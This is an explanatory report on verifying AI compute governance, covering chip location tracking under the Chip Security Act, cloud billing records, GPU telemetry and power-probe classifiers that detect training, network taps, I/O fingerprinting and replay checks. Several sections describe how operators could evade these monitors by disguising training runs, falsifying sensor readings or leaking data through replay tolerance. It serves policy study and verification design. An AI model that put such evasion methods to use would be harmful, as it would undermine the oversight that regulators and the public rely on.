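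An earlier draft from the House Rules Committee would also have required exporters to report credible information that a chip was not at its licensed location. A June amendment text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) adds an official assessment of which mechanisms are feasible and what they would cost. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates federal spending under the March version at $12 million up to 2031, assuming that Congress provides the money.

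### Fleet Intelligence

Before Congress acted, Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, by Nvidia's count, and that the company will also check customers' sites after delivery. The records will support the Commerce Department's audits.

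The requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. A hundred thousand GPUs is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, which includes other makers' products. Smugglers will not run the tool voluntarily. It is mainly useful for making customers who have resold their chips explain why those chips no longer report.

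### Objections and replies

The chip industry argued for more than a year that such tracking was untested. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements new, unproven and possibly unworkable. Supporters point to a demonstration of delay-based checks on H100s, described in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026). According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, US officials had also named the method as an option in early 2025, when they set conditions for certain foreign buyers.

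Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia was more positive in private. According to Infobae, he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives said in technical discussions that of course they could do it, but never put anything in writing. Nvidia didn't confirm this. Foster has an interest in the bill, but Nvidia's announcement in November fits his account. The objection that nobody has tried the method is now weak, but nobody has shown how well it works at scale against owners who want to defeat it.

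Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that operators could route location signals through other countries. This would defeat a system that relies on internet addresses, but not one that measures signal delay. Hoefer also expects law-abiding companies to bear most of the burden while smugglers continue as before. Those companies would indeed do most of the reporting, but many smuggled chips are first sold to apparently legitimate buyers, who would later have to account for them.

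The security objection deserves more weight. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that a required location feature could compromise the systems that contain the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the bill's text forbids backdoors. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* notes that software experts told Reuters location checks are possible without weakening a chip's security.

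Forbidding deliberate backdoors doesn't prevent accidental flaws. Lava, the firm that found the exposed GPUs, also found a serious bug in the Nvidia monitoring tool running on them, which let a stranger crash the monitoring. This suggests keeping any software required for location checks small and open to outside examination. The bug isn't a reason to reject location checks in particular, since operators already use such tools for their own purposes.

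Foreign customers may distrust the feature however well Nvidia builds it. China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned Nvidia about backdoors, which the company denies having. The trade association ITI complains in Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that one version of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which would examine what customers run as well as where. The Chip Security Act would let officials locate a diverted chip but not disable it. Foster plans to go further next year with a bill requiring each advanced chip to check that it has a valid licence before operating. A foreign buyer could reasonably fear that officials will eventually be able to disable chips.

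### Chips in the right place with the wrong user

Hoefer points out that knowing where a chip is has little value without knowing who uses it. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and a landmark server would measure the same distance to it in either case.

The Commerce Department's remote-access rule of November 2026 tries to deal with this by basing the need for an export licence on how much capacity a data centre will provide to companies from China and certain other countries. To check compliance, a verifier needs an inventory of the site, a record of how much capacity each customer rents, and evidence of who owns each customer, but location checks help only with the inventory.

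Nvidia says it is applying the rule worldwide and wants Congress to give it a firmer legal basis (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The AI Overwatch Act, another part of the defence package, also has provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies.

### Google's TPUs and Chinese accelerators

Most of these methods depend on one company selling a chip to another that uses it. When Google has TPUs made for its own data centres, there is no sale to record and no customer to vet. Production records still exist, because outside companies make the chips and memory. Site inspections work as well as they do for GPUs.

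Signal checks could work too, if the TPU has a protected key. But Google would supply the chip, the key and the building, and would employ everyone who could contradict its figures. So another state would want to run its own landmarks and receive the list of public keys when the chips left the factory. Fleet Intelligence doesn't help here, because Nvidia makes it for its own customers.

The Chip Security Act may cover some of these chips. In the March version, the duty applies when a chip goes abroad or changes hands there, even without a sale, so it would seem to cover a sufficiently powerful TPU that Google sent to its own data centre in Europe. It would not apply to chips that stayed in the United States, which makes sense for a law against smuggling but leaves a large gap for a treaty verifier.

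Chinese accelerators are the hardest to count and locate. American law can't require Huawei to put an American location check in its chips, and China would be very unlikely to accept one. Production records from outside China are also unreliable. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, in which case TSMC's records would have listed those companies as the buyers. Outsiders have no comparable records for chips made in Chinese factories.

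Foreign governments can still estimate production from what Chinese chipmakers import, such as manufacturing equipment and memory, and use satellites to look for large data centres. An actual inventory would require China's cooperation, including declarations from its factories and inspections of its sites, and the United States would presumably have to offer the same in return. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the two countries would check each other's enforcement.

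## Observing how chips are being used

A chip that stays in its licensed data centre can still train an undeclared model. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and similar tools show where a chip is, but a verifier needs other evidence to learn what it is doing. Cloud companies' business records are the least intrusive source. The hardware's own sensors reveal more, and devices the verifier attaches to power cables or network links reveal even more.

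### What cloud providers already record

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records for AI regulators, as banks do for financial regulators. To bill a customer, a provider must know which machines it assigned and for how long. A customer can give a false name but can hardly alter the provider's record of the hardware. Providers also measure power use and traffic between servers to keep their clusters running, and some log how heavily each accelerator's arithmetic units and memory are used. They don't normally inspect customers' code or data.

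The billing record gives an upper limit on compute. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days. At peak BF16 speed, the chips could do

20,000 × 5.18 × 10⁶ seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations.

At 40% utilisation, the total is 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The record doesn't show what the customer used the chips for. But the limit lets a regulator ignore nearly all customers, because few rent enough chips to train a very large model. Heim and colleagues say that reaching 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. That figure seems too high, since the same formula gives about 38,000 H100s in BF16.

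The network layout further narrows what the chips could be doing. The 20,000 chips could all work on the same model if they sit in one cluster with fast links, but probably not if they are spread over many sites with slow links. A customer could also divide a training run between providers so that each sees only part of the total. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total, because a customer that can do 10¹⁹ operations per second is worth questioning even if it leaves after a week.

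Sensor logs can be incomplete even where logging is routine. *OmniPilot* (2026) describes a tool for choosing how to run language models on a shared cluster. The paper uses records from all the cluster's users, with names replaced by codes, and about 92% of the jobs have usage statistics. A regulator relying on such statistics would need another source for the remaining 8%, though the scheduler should still show which machines those jobs occupied.

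The provider controls all of these records, which helps a regulator check a customer. This helps much less when the developer owns its data centres, as Google and Meta do, although Heim and colleagues would apply the duties to internal use as well. To protect confidentiality, they suggest giving regulators summary figures on request and keeping detailed records private unless an investigation requires them. They judged feasibility from privacy policies, published data and interviews with six providers, but did not test their approach against customers trying to hide their activity.

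### Reporting duties

Few laws yet require providers to hand these records over. President Biden's 2023 executive order required owners to report the location of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, about 100,000 H100s in BF16. It also led the Department of Commerce (2024) to propose a rule requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Two months later, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed.

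A draft bill in the U.S. Congress (2026), dated 11 January, would have the department require providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, to find out whether certain foreign entities are training AI models in American data centres. This suggests no such duty was in force at the start of 2026. The remote-access rule of November 2026 gives exporters a reason to ask who will use a data centre, but that is different from a standing duty to report training runs.

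According to Heim and colleagues, the European Union requires owners of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy performance, including power use and the volume of data traffic in and out. The reports for 2023 were due by May 2024. At 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the threshold is 500 H100-equivalents, which is quite a small AI cluster. But the reports cover whole buildings, so they don't show which customer used the power or for what.

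### Reading the chip's own sensors

Every recent Nvidia GPU measures its own power draw, temperature and activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether these readings are enough to tell that a chip is training a model. They read nine counters once a second:

- the share of time the GPU was active, and the share its memory was active;
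- the amount of memory in use;
- power draw and temperature;
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory;
- the data sent and received over the link to the host computer.

Reading these counters doesn't noticeably slow the chip, but more detailed readings can slow it a lot. Rahman and Tajdari cite a method based on Nvidia's debugging profiler that adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a job that normally takes an hour would take at least 13 hours.

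The researchers ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. The hardware included servers with eight data-centre chips. Of the jobs, 867 were training runs, some with language models of up to 70 billion parameters, and 352 were inference runs, mostly with language models. The other 185 included scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. The researchers had disguised 421 of the training runs as something else.

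Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. It uses 30 seconds of readings to detect whether the chip is training a model. The table shows how well it did in different tests.

| Test | Accuracy or detection rate |
|---|---|
| Jobs of all kinds, including disguised training | 98.2% |
| A GPU model missing from the classifier's training data | 99.4–100% |
| A new kind of disguise, by someone without access to the classifier | 95.2% on average |
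| A new kind of disguise, by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier | 43–87% |

The classifier's result on new GPU models is impressive, but it had been trained on similar jobs run on the other eight GPUs, so much of the test workload resembled its training data. The variety of GPUs used in training also mattered. When Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on one consumer GPU and tested it on data-centre GPUs, accuracy often fell below 50%.

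A classifier that is 98.2% accurate can still raise many false alarms. This one wrongly flagged about 3% of the readings from chips that were not training. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 jobs, 100 of which are training runs, and the same error rates apply to whole jobs. The classifier would flag 99 of the training runs and about 300 other jobs, so three-quarters of its alarms would be false. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each alarm went to a regulator. The provider could reduce the number of false alarms by checking only customers who rent thousands of chips. It could also combine readings over several days, although that won't help if the classifier makes the same mistake about a job every time.

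The provider can combine the classifier with billing records to set a tighter limit on training compute. If the 20,000 H100s in the earlier example were classified as training 70% of the time, the customer could have used at most 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations for training in BF16, or about 2.9 × 10²⁵ at 40% utilisation. Even with perfect classification, the provider would still have to estimate utilisation, because the counters don't provide it.

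### Who can alter the readings

Rahman and Tajdari consider two parties who might want to hide training. A cloud customer controls only its own programs. The provider reads the counters, so the customer can change what the chip does but can't falsify the readings. The owner of the data centre controls all the software and could report invented readings or replay old ones.

To rely on an owner's readings, a verifier would need three protections: a way to read the chip's counters without interference from the owner, a signature showing that the readings are fresh and come from that chip, and proof that the monitoring program is the approved version. Rahman and Tajdari assumed all three were in place and did not build them. Their experiments therefore included workloads meant to deceive the verifier, all of which they designed themselves, but no falsified sensor readings.

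The sensors' accuracy is also uncertain. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Nvidia's documentation gives an accuracy of ±5% for power readings on its early-2010s Fermi and Kepler chips, but no figure for the A100's energy counter. An error of that size would have little effect on a classifier that looks for patterns, but it would directly affect any estimate of compute from electricity use, and such estimates are already imprecise.

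The counters reveal fairly little of a customer's confidential information. They do not show the model's weights, its training data, or the text that users type, but they show how much memory a job takes and when it runs, which might interest a competitor.

### What separates training from serving

Each training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimiser update, which changes the model's weights. Serving a model needs only the forward pass, so training on a given number of tokens takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model on them.

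Rahman and Tajdari think a developer can't hide this extra energy without training less. That is true for a fixed number of tokens, but the counters don't show how many tokens a chip has processed. Training on a million tokens takes about as much arithmetic as reading three million. So the energy total is weak evidence by itself, and the classifier also needs the pattern of the readings over time.

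Training produces a distinctive pattern because the same three parts repeat, often for weeks. The optimiser update does little arithmetic for the amount of memory it reads and writes, so power drops briefly each time. When training runs on several chips, they also share their adjustments in regular bursts of traffic. Serving tends to be less regular, because requests arrive at different times and answers vary in length. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on multiple GPUs, even when their classifier had not been trained on that kind of disguise, and they attribute this partly to the traffic between chips. This is encouraging for regulators, who care mostly about large clusters, but the experiments used at most eight GPUs at a time.

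### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning mixes text generation and training, because the model learns from answers it writes. If the developer trains on every token the model writes, writing accounts for a quarter of the computation, or 2 of every 8 operations. But writing uses the chips less efficiently than training does. If utilisation is 5% while writing and 40% while training, writing takes up 73% of the chips' time. If the developer trains on only one answer in ten, that share rises to 96%.

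When a training run spends most of its time generating answers to train on, a classifier that looks at 30 seconds of readings would label most of the run as inference, correctly for those 30 seconds. Many developers also generate the answers and train on them on separate machines, so some chips never train. The regulator has to decide whether generating the answers counts as training. Under the European Commission's rules for the 10²⁵ threshold, it generally would, because generating private training data counts towards the total. To identify this work, a verifier would have to look at the whole cluster and notice, for instance, that the chips generating answers regularly receive new weights from the chips doing the training.

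The types of training run Rahman and Tajdari describe in their main text don't include reinforcement learning, so the 98.2% figure provides little evidence about it. This is a serious gap because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning.

### Chips from other makers

Other companies' chips have comparable sensors. AMD's management software reports power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use, and Google gives users of its TPUs figures such as memory use and the share of time a chip is busy. But the makers define and update these readings differently, and Rahman and Tajdari tested only Nvidia hardware.

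The difference between training and serving comes from the mathematics of neural networks, so it should leave some trace on any chip. A classifier trained on data from Nvidia GPUs probably wouldn't recognise that trace on a TPU, given how badly some classifiers transferred from one Nvidia GPU model to another. Someone would have to collect new data for each maker's chips. Chips designed only for serving are easier to verify, since their design may allow a verifier to rule out large-scale training.

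### A probe that the verifier owns

A verifier who doesn't trust a chip's own sensors can measure its current from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads and 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it hadn't seen before.

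The owner of the data centre can't forge this signal with software, because the current changes only if the chip's activity changes. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28–69%. For each disguise, they tested a classifier trained on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training runs for three of the disguises. For the fourth, it caught 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule aimed at the optimiser update. The researchers invented these disguises too, and they describe the tests as a first look rather than a full evaluation.

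The setup was also favourable because Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every five-second recording of training contained at least one complete optimiser update, the part that is easiest to recognise. Updates can be further apart in a large run. Training a model with 405 billion parameters, with one update for every 16 million tokens, would take about six seconds per step on 16,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, so some five-second recordings would miss the update. Longer recordings should solve this, but nobody has yet shown that the method works on a large cluster or on another type of chip.

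Readings this fast could reveal more than the verifier is entitled to know. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals to work out a neural network's structure and even its weights. Their classifier's accuracy barely changed when they kept only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second, so an agreement could limit the sampling rate. It could also have the probe transmit only the classifier's result. The verifier would still need access to the machines and a way to stop anyone tampering with the probes.

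### Tapping the network

The work of a large cluster also shows up in its network traffic. A network tap copies the data on a link while letting the original continue to its destination. On an optical fibre, a passive tap can be a splitter that sends part of the light to a second receiver. An active tap receives the data and retransmits it, so it can change the data or its timing.

Engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world "north-south" and traffic within it "east-west". North-south traffic includes users' prompts, the model's answers and the operator's instructions. East-west traffic is far heavier, because the accelerators constantly exchange intermediate results. In the research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (updated April 2026), Cankaya estimates the cost of tapping each part of the network as a share of the data centre's cost.

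| Where the taps are | What they could observe | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| At the boundary | Prompts, answers and instructions | Under 0.01% |
| Between accelerators and storage | Training data read, weights loaded and saved | 0.3–0.5% |
| Between accelerators | Intermediate results and adjustments to weights | 0.2–1.5% |

The boundary estimate starts from 256 Hopper GPUs that serve a DeepSeek model and produce 385,000 tokens a second. If the service sends each token in its own message of 250 bytes, that makes about 0.77 gigabits per second. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 gigabits per second. Cankaya multiplies this by 100 for safety, which gives 60 terabits per second, and prices the equipment:

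150 programmable chips × $5,000 + 300 optical transceivers × $450 = $885,000.

Epoch AI estimates the cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre at $9.3 billion, so the taps would cost 0.0095% of that. The figure for the taps covers only materials. The full cost of monitoring would be much higher because it would also include engineering, installation, guards, data storage and the facility that would later check the records.

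The estimate also assumes that the data centre mainly serves models. If a company trains one model across several sites, the sites have to exchange adjustments to the weights. For a model with 405 billion parameters, one full set of 16-bit adjustments is 810 gigabytes. Sending a set every six seconds requires about 1.1 terabits per second, which is nearly twice the basic estimate but far below the hundredfold allowance. Boundary taps therefore still seem cheap compared with the data centre, though the exact percentage is less certain.

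Taps inside the data centre are harder to build. The traffic is so heavy that Cankaya expects a verifier to record only random samples of what passes between accelerators. Passive splitters work only on fibre, but many chips in the same rack communicate over copper. A tap also misses traffic that stays below its level of the network. For example, some of Google's TPU pods contain more than 9,000 chips, so taps between pods would miss a lot of work within each one.

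Financial regulators and exchanges already use similar equipment. The German stock exchange uses dozens of programmable taps to record exactly when trades happen. This shows the hardware can work when some of the people being monitored have a reason to cheat, but nobody has yet built the system for an AI data centre.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

An ordinary tap would give the verifier customers' conversations and the company's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that gives the verifier only hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. If the operator later hands over the data, the verifier can use the hash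 to check whether it is the original.

The proposal works as follows:

1. The operator closes every connection between the cluster and the outside world except those that pass through the device, and inspectors monitor the site to make sure.
2. A server decrypts incoming traffic before it reaches the device. If the traffic has to stay encrypted, the operator keeps the keys so that the checking facility can read it later.
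3. The operator and the verifier each choose a random number and commit to it before seeing the other's. They then combine the two. If one chooses 1011 and the other 0110, they write a 1 wherever the digits differ and get 1101. Neither side can control the result.
4. The device uses these random numbers to overwrite the parts of each packet's address label that a sender could otherwise choose freely and use to carry a hidden message.
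5. It holds the packets for a moment and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message either.
6. It calculates a hash for each group of packets and sends the verifier only the hashes. The operator stores the original data.
7. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes. The operator sends the matching prompts and answers to a secure facility, which replays the work and checks that it gives the same hashes.

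Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store, but the facility has to replay more to check each one. Suppose each group has 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and the model writes answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, so checking it means replaying both answers.

The verifier can check a random sample of the records instead of all of them. If 0.1% of the records are false, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record, however many records there are.

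### Doing without a processor that both sides trust

A state might refuse to install another state's chip in its data centre, and inspecting a chip for hidden circuits is very difficult. Cankaya and colleagues avoid this problem by letting each side watch the other's equipment. The verifier supplies the processor that calculates the hashes. A splitter copies the processor's output to the operator, who can recalculate the hashes from its own data to confirm that nothing else is leaving. The operator supplies a second device that evens out the timing of the hashes, in case the verifier's processor is using it to send information. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that this device hasn't changed the hashes. Both sides therefore rely on splitters and similar optical parts, which have no software to corrupt.

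Hashes of very short texts would still reveal the text. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens that a model can produce and find the one that matches. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least 10 tokens in each message, or covering many messages with one hash.

### Projected overheads

Almost all the overhead figures are projections. For 100,000 Hopper GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, at 200 bytes per token, the operator would have to store

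2 × 10⁸ tokens per second × 200 bytes × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁸ bytes

a year, or 1,260 petabytes. At €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, this would cost about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues put at under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. With a separate hash for every token, the verifier would need another 200 petabytes. Grouping 100 packets per hash would reduce that to 2 petabytes, and the operator could save much more by storing only the text and not the standard wrapping around each token.

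Holding packets back would delay them by about 10 to 100 milliseconds. A model takes around 30 milliseconds to generate a token, so a user might notice a slightly slower start but hardly any change in speed after that.

The only speed Cankaya and colleagues measured was that of a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. The 100,000-GPU cluster would send about 320 gigabits per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Python is slow, and other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at 100 gigabits per second, so the gap doesn't show that the design is unworkable. But nobody has built the complete device or tested it against an operator trying to defeat it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small demonstration would take a few engineers several months.

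### What could still get past the device

The largest remaining gap is in the model's answers. Replaying a prompt doesn't always give the same text, so the checking facility has to accept small differences, which an operator could use to leak information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak up to 40 megabits per second this way. Cankaya's research note roughly estimates that only 100 bits per second could pass boundary taps, presumably because it assumes much more accurate replay. An operator could export a one-terabyte model in less than three days at the higher rate but would need more than 2,000 years at the lower one, so the accuracy of the replay matters more than the design of the tap.

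The device is meant to stop the results of hidden work from getting out, but it doesn't prevent the work itself and does little to restrict what comes in. A developer training a model may bring in the data once and send out almost nothing for months, so traffic across the boundary is a poor indicator of how many operations the chips performed. Taps on the links to storage would help, because a long training run normally reads large amounts of data and saves copies of its weights.

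Cankaya and colleagues argue that if enough of the sampled records pass the check, the operator had neither the time nor the spare chips for hidden work. This holds only if the declared work keeps the cluster fully occupied. Suppose the operator has 20,000 H100s and the checks show that its declared work over 60 days needed 70% of the available chip-hours. At 40% utilisation in BF16, the other 30% would be enough for 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

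## Checking that reported work is the work that was done

An operator can log every job and still describe some of them falsely. Baker and colleagues break the verification of rules on large-scale AI into four subgoals:

- The operator produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims.
- The declared models, data and code comply with the rules, for example by passing a required safety test.
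- The declared work accounts for everything that the known data centres did.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, with which to break the rules.

Chip inventories and searches for hidden facilities serve the last subgoal, but the other three require evidence about the work itself.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification to provide this evidence.

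| Layer | What it would do | New hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Owners may have to replace chips that aren't secure enough |
| Network taps | The verifier compares data passing between chips with the declared work | Taps fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned parts next to the chip |
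| Analog sensors | Readings such as power use show whether the declared jobs add up to the total | Sensors fit existing chips, but the analysis probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | None |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | None |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect their own evidence | None |

According to Baker and colleagues, a full version of any one of the six layers could verify compliance without the others, and the layers are largely independent. If three independent layers each caught half of all violations, together they would catch 87.5%. But the taps and the sensors both rely on trusted clusters for analysis, so a flaw in those clusters would weaken both layers at once.

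States could set up the last three layers soonest, but how well those layers work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

### Comparing a developer's figures

Erben and colleagues describe a much simpler check that the European Commission could make now, which is to compare the hardware and architecture estimates that they want every developer to report. Because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, they would treat only a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. The Commission could also make its own estimate from the energy used in training.

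Allowing a tenfold discrepancy is too lenient near a threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations and reports 9 × 10²⁴, just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Even if the regulator's energy-based estimate were exactly right, it would be only 4.4 times the reported figure. A developer could also falsify all its inputs consistently, which would leave no gap between its own two estimates. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this check can't detect fraud, because the regulator never gets access to the hardware.

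Cloud providers' records would be more independent evidence, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need foreign governments' help or the power to enforce EU law abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could instead voluntarily ask their providers for the data and submit it as proof.

### How replay works

Replay gives stronger evidence because somebody does part of the work again. It has four steps:

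1. The operator records each job, including the input, the output, the model and the software. It sends the verifier only a hash of each record.
2. Once the verifier has the hashes, it picks some of them at random.
3. The operator gives the matching records to a computer that both sides trust. The computer checks them against the hashes and runs the jobs again.
4. The computer compares the new results with the recorded ones and tells the verifier only whether they match.

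Let f be the fraction of records that are false. A record picked at random is genuine with probability 1 − f. If the verifier picks k records independently, they are all genuine with probability (1 − f)ᵏ, so the chance of picking at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one false record. When the fraction of false records, f, is small, a 95% chance requires about 3 ÷ f samples, so 0.1% would require 3,000. The total number of records doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the sample.

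This makes replay cheap for a model in service. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, considers a check of 3,200 requests with 6,000 tokens each, for a model with 100 billion active parameters:

2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

That is about three hours' work for one H100 at 40% utilisation. The model would use 100,000 times as much compute to process 2 trillion tokens, which is roughly the daily traffic of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

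### What the formula assumes

The check assumes that the operator cannot predict the sample or change a record after sending its hash, and it also depends on other assumptions that are easier to overlook.

The samples have to be independent. Cankaya's 3,200 requests come from 50 batches of 64, because the verifier reruns whole batches. If 0.1% of requests are false and scattered at random, the check has a 96% chance of including at least one. If the false requests instead fill 0.1% of the batches, the verifier in effect has only 50 samples, and the chance falls to 5%. To reach 96% in both cases, the verifier would have to sample many more batches.

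The fraction f is a share of records, not of operations. One record might cover a short answer and another a week of training, so a single false record for a large job could go unnoticed among a million small ones. The verifier can prevent this by making each record's chance of selection proportional to its chip-hours.

Replay must also be accurate. If it detects only half of the false records, the verifier needs about 600 samples instead of 300. If it wrongly rejects 1% of genuine records, a sample of 300 from an honest operator has a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so a single alarm is very weak evidence of cheating.

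Finally, the formula covers only the records that exist. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use the term "compute accounting" for showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation, and warn that this is hard with most methods. They also say the trusted computing infrastructure that replay needs would be hard to achieve, because both states must believe it won't leak their secrets.

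### Replaying part of a training run

Training is harder to sample because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proof-of-learning, in which the developer regularly saves the weights and records which data it used between saves. The verifier then repeats the training between some of the saved points.

Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, in steps of 16 million tokens, takes about 975,000 steps. If the developer saves the weights every 1,000 steps, there are 975 segments of about 3.9 × 10²² operations each. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need 27 hours to rerun one segment and about five weeks to rerun 30. Checking 30 segments would give a 95% chance of detecting a false one only if at least a tenth of all the segments were false.

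If the developer saved the weights after every step, the verifier could replay single steps with a thousandth of the compute, but the 16-bit weights alone would take up about 790 petabytes. The verifier also has to rule out code and data designed to pass a partial replay without being what the operator claims, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

### Why the same job gives different results

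A replay of honestly reported work may not match the original exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. In the 16-bit format FP16, the largest number is 65,504, and the numbers near it are 32 apart. Suppose a chip adds 65,504, −65,504 and 1. If it adds the first two numbers first, it gets 0, and adding 1 gives 1. If it adds −65,504 and 1 first, the result rounds back to −65,504, and adding 65,504 gives 0.

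Chips differ in exactly this way. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, gave two Nvidia GPUs a calculation whose true answer is 0.002:

65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001.

The A100 returned 0.0020 and the L40S returned 0.

Chips from different makers can differ more. Kim and colleagues report that Nvidia's Hopper GPUs keep running totals in 14 bits when they multiply FP8 matrices, while Intel's Gaudi chips use the 32-bit format FP32, which has 24 bits of precision. As a simplified example, if a chip adds 1 to a total 20,000 times with 14 bits of precision, the total stops growing at 16,384, because 16,385 needs a fifteenth bit. With 24 bits, it reaches 20,000. In the more precise version of FP8, the largest number is 240 on the Gaudi 2 and 448 on Nvidia's chips.

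Results can vary on a single kind of chip too. When other requests join a batch, the software may divide the matrices differently and so add the numbers in a different order, which can change the result slightly. Even a tiny difference can change which token the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model produced 80 different answers when given the same input 1,000 times, even though it always took the most likely token.

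### Accepting small differences

A verifier can allow for this noise with a statistical test. In a method proposed by Karvonen and colleagues, the operator and the verifier share the random seed that determines how the model chooses among likely tokens. The verifier runs the prompt and the whole answer through a trusted copy of the model to find which token the copy would have chosen at each position. Because the verifier doesn't generate a new answer, one early difference doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. Processing the text all at once is also three to five times as fast as generating it.

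Over 98% of tokens match exactly when the operator is honest. When a token doesn't match, the test measures how much higher the verifier's copy scored its own token than the operator's, and averages this difference over many tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues tried the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, collecting about a million tokens from each of nine set-ups per model. Some set-ups were honest but used different GPUs or software. Others changed something that matters, such as compressing the weights to 4 bits, which a provider might do to save money. The researchers measured how well the scores separated the two groups while limiting false alarms to 1%. On their scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The test scored above 0.999 against 4-bit weights with 300 tokens. Smaller changes, such as storing the KV cache in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000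 tokens to detect.

A verifier that accepts more kinds of honest hardware and software has to tolerate more dishonest changes. The test was weaker when the researchers accepted answers from both A100s and H200s as honest, and for the largest model it could no longer reliably detect a slight change in the randomness setting or a rare sampling bug. They also left one honest software package out of this model's main results because the differences it produced were as large as those from an 8-bit cache.

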